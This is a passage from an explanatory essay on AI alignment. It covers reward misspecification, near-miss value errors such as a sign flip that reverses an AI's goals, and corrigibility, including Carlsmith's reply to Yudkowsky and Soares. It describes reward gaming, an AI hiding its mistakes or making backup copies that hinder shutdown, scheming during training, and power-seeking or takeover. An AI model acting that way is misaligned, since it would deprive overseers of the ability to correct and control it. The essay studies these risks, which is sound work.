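An equal split is best in both cases. With square roots, the person still gets 3.16 out of a possible 4.47 when b is zero, a loss of about 29%. With logarithms, the loss grows without bound as b approaches zero. The square root might suit parks and libraries, since a town with no libraries can still be a good place to live. The logarithm is closer to food and water, because no amount of food makes up for having no water.

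Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall low enough. The person then eventually ends up arbitrarily badly off, whatever method the robot uses to pursue its goal. In the square-root example, the loss is limited because b cannot fall below zero.

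The strength of the optimisation matters too. If the robot starts from an equal split and moves only one unit from b to a, the square-root value drops from 4.47 to 4.45, which the person would hardly notice. If it starts with 1 unit of a and 9 of b, pursuing its incomplete goal helps at first, raising the value from 4 to 4.47 as the split becomes equal. The value falls only if the robot keeps going.

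The harm from leaving something out of the goal also depends on whether the person can do without it, even if its weight is small. If the person values b only a tenth as much, so that the total is √a + 0.1√b, the best possible value is 3.18 and ignoring b still achieves 3.16. But if the total is log a + 0.1 log b, ignoring b is still disastrous, because the total falls without limit as b approaches zero.

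### Wrong weights and extra goals

Giving something too little weight is often much less harmful than leaving it out. Suppose the person's true value is log a + log b, but the robot's goal counts b only half as much as a. The robot will choose about 6.7 units of a and 3.3 of b, which gives her a value of 3.10 instead of 3.22. This loss is small, whereas the robot that ignores b ruins her, even though both robots' goals are "almost right".

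*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes faulty rewards for AI systems in a similar way. A reward has the wrong weights if it includes everything that matters but gets the relative importance wrong, as when a traffic system trades off journey times against acceleration at the wrong rate. It has the wrong scope if it measures something over only part of the area that matters. Scope errors resemble the missing attribute, because the system is not rewarded for protecting anything outside the measured area.

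However, some small errors in weight are serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that value a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Suppose a system should get 100 points for reaching its goal, but its designers also give it 5 points for every moment it spends one step away. After reaching the goal, it must spend about 1,000 moments elsewhere before it can try again. Pursuing the goal therefore earns about 0.1 points per moment on average, while waiting next to it earns 5. As a result, the system never reaches the goal, even though the reward for reaching it is 20 times the reward for a moment of waiting.

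We can't judge how dangerous a goal is by how much of it is right. An error is dangerous if the system can gain a lot by exploiting it and people cannot do without what the system sacrifices. *Value is Fragile* gives good reasons to think that some omissions would meet both conditions if the system were a superintelligence with unlimited power. Those reasons are weaker for a system that makes one limited change and stops.

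### Near misses that are worse than failure

An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to value their suffering. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse. In his simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, V, and a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory. The AI now maximises −V and creates the worst world it can by human standards. Such an error does more harm the more accurately the builders have described what people care about.

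Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory and independent checks would probably prevent it. In a somewhat more plausible example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of beings with severe mental illness. Their suffering would be less intense than in the first example because the AI would not be trying to cause it.

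People have made similar mistakes. In 2016, staff on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked a colleague, Charles Delavan, whether an email asking the campaign's chairman to change his password was genuine. Delavan later said that he meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of random letters would have done no harm.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation, assuming that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but reversing the goal could create nearly all the rest. The goal therefore does more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he has not decided whether the risk of reversal makes concern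 about suffering harmful overall. Still, the calculation shows why a very unlikely error can matter if its effects are large enough.

On this view, the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research, because it takes some research to get an AI close to human values, and perfect research would prevent any miss. But Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that cares only about paperclips might simulate creatures in terrible pain if the simulations were useful, whereas an AI with nearly human values might avoid the worst kinds of pain. Near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer beings that can suffer.

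In response to the same worry, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* recommends that an AI's design be far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. The risk of such an outcome is called a hyperexistential risk. But an AI that maximises V is very close to one that maximises −V. Besides the danger of a random error, anyone who wanted to blackmail the AI could use its description of the worst possible world to choose the most effective threat.

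One possible remedy is to give the AI a decoy, by making it believe that the worst thing in the universe is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with this paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Arbital predicts that this would fail, because the AI could see that the only reason anybody would produce the paper is that the AI dislikes it. The AI would then have a reason to leave the decoy out of the goals of any successor it built.

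The article favors withholding a full account of human values from an early task-directed AI. Builders could instead teach it to avoid large side effects in general, and to use the same label for death and for anything worse. Such an AI would have no description of a fate worse than death, so reversing its goals would not lead it to one. One reader objected that learning what people like also seems to involve learning what they dislike. Another noted that an AI that treats death and worse fates alike would have no preference between them if they were the only options.

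If Tomasik and Arbital are right, the risk corollary understates the danger of some near-solutions, which carry a risk that most badly designed AIs don't. But the argument applies mainly to near-solutions of full-coverage Friendly AI. A task-directed AI that knows much less about human values is further from that target and may be safer for that reason. The argument also shows that an AI's design can be close to correct without its goals being even roughly right, since changing a single sign in a program can reverse its goals.

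### Near-solutions that improve

Christiano has argued that small errors in corrigibility are less dangerous than small errors in values, because a nearly corrigible AI will help people to correct it. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to protect them, since correction would mean less of what it wants. But suppose an AI wants its operators to stay in control and doesn't realise that a backup copy of itself makes it harder to switch off. When they ask about the copy, it tells them the truth and helps them delete it. Each such correction makes the AI more corrigible, which makes the next fault easier to find.

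This works only if the AI's faults are not in the parts that support correction, and if its operators notice the faults in time. An AI that accepted every instruction and every shutdown but hid evidence of its own mistakes would be corrigible in most respects, yet its operators might not know that it needed correcting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide a formal parallel. In a second version of their model, the person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can change its goal or switch it off. Suppose she has the same square-root values as before and starts with 1 unit of a and 9 of b. She tells the robot to increase a, which she currently values more at the margin. If the robot moves one unit from b to a between checks, she can stop it at the fourth check, when she has 5 units of each and their total value to her has risen from 4 to 4.47. If it moves eight units before the first check,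 she has 9 units of a and 1 of b, and the total value is still 4. If it moves nine, the total value falls to 3.16.

She never has to write down everything she values in a single goal, but the model requires that she know which attributes matter most to her at each check and that the robot work slowly compared with her reactions. The robot must also not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and she could guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately. If the robot can also hold constant everything that is not in its current goal, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections eventually lead to the best possible state.

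Finally, the robot must not prevent her from changing its goal. The model assumes it won't, so although the model shows that correction can make up for incomplete goals, it doesn't show the other half of Christiano's claim, that a nearly corrigible AI would keep accepting correction.

### Motives that limit actions

Carlsmith replies to the fragility argument in an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, which happen to lead to good behaviour during training but would cause catastrophe in more powerful systems. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the drives will be strange, and he accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he denies that builders have to create AIs that are fit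 to pursue long-term goals with such force.

They should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely mainly because their motives concern actions rather than long-term results. An AI that simply refuses to lie checks whether its next action is a lie, so it will not lie today even if telling the truth means it will tell five lies next week. Someone can still instruct this AI to make money over ten years, but its refusal to lie, resist shutdown or seize power limits how it does so.

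Carlsmith expects such motives to tolerate more error. He compares recognising pictures of cats with producing the most cat-like picture possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise nearly every cat, even in unfamiliar photographs, but the picture that best fits its concept may look nothing like a cat. Similarly, an AI that uses a slightly wrong concept of honesty only to reject dishonest actions may behave well in every situation it meets. Even when the concept causes a mistake, the mistake need not involve taking over the world, whereas most long-term goals give a powerful AI some reason to seek power.

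An AI with perfect values may be less safe than an imperfect but obedient one. Carlsmith argues that if an AI could easily take control of the world, perfect long-term values would give it a reason to do so, since it could then do more good. People might like the result, but they would still have lost control. The risk corollary treats a complete solution as safe, which is true only if "safe" means that the outcome is good, rather than that people remain in charge.

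Carlsmith's reply depends on several conditions:

- **Limited options:** the AI does not have many easy ways to seize power. If it does, blocking some of them with rules may only lead it to the nearest one that the rules allow.
- **Balanced motives:** its objections to seizing power are strong enough to outweigh the benefits, but not so strong that it is too cautious to be useful.
- **No scheming:** it does not behave well in training merely to mislead its developers.
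- **Good generalisation:** its good behaviour carries over from situations in which it could do little harm to ones in which it could do a lot.

The first condition is especially important because the comparison with recognising cats no longer holds when an AI searches hard for ways around its own rules. Like the fallible judge of plans described earlier, a rule that is nearly always right will still allow some bad plans if the AI searches through enough possibilities. Such a search puts the rule under almost as much pressure as a goal the AI pursues directly.

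Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute the last condition. They expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's abilities while it has no chance to seize power, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. He also notes that current models behave fairly well in many situations outside their training. He thinks nobody has made a rigorous case that slightly wrong motives for obeying instructions, as opposed to slightly wrong long-term goals, usually lead to catastrophe.

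In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he now puts less weight on the original fragility argument. He thinks current technology is too crude to produce an AI that has all human values but one. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but that, outside it, are best satisfied by outcomes very different from what developers hoped for. If so, the near misses of *Value is Fragile* are unlikely to happen, and the important question is how far good behaviour in training carries over to other situations.

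The break-ins of July 2026 count against relying on good everyday behaviour, although the agents seem to have had a recognisable aim rather than a strange drive. Carlsmith is mostly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still restrain and which could help with further safety research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with strange drives to refuse power, and wants researchers to find another way to build superintelligent AIs before anyone has to take that risk.
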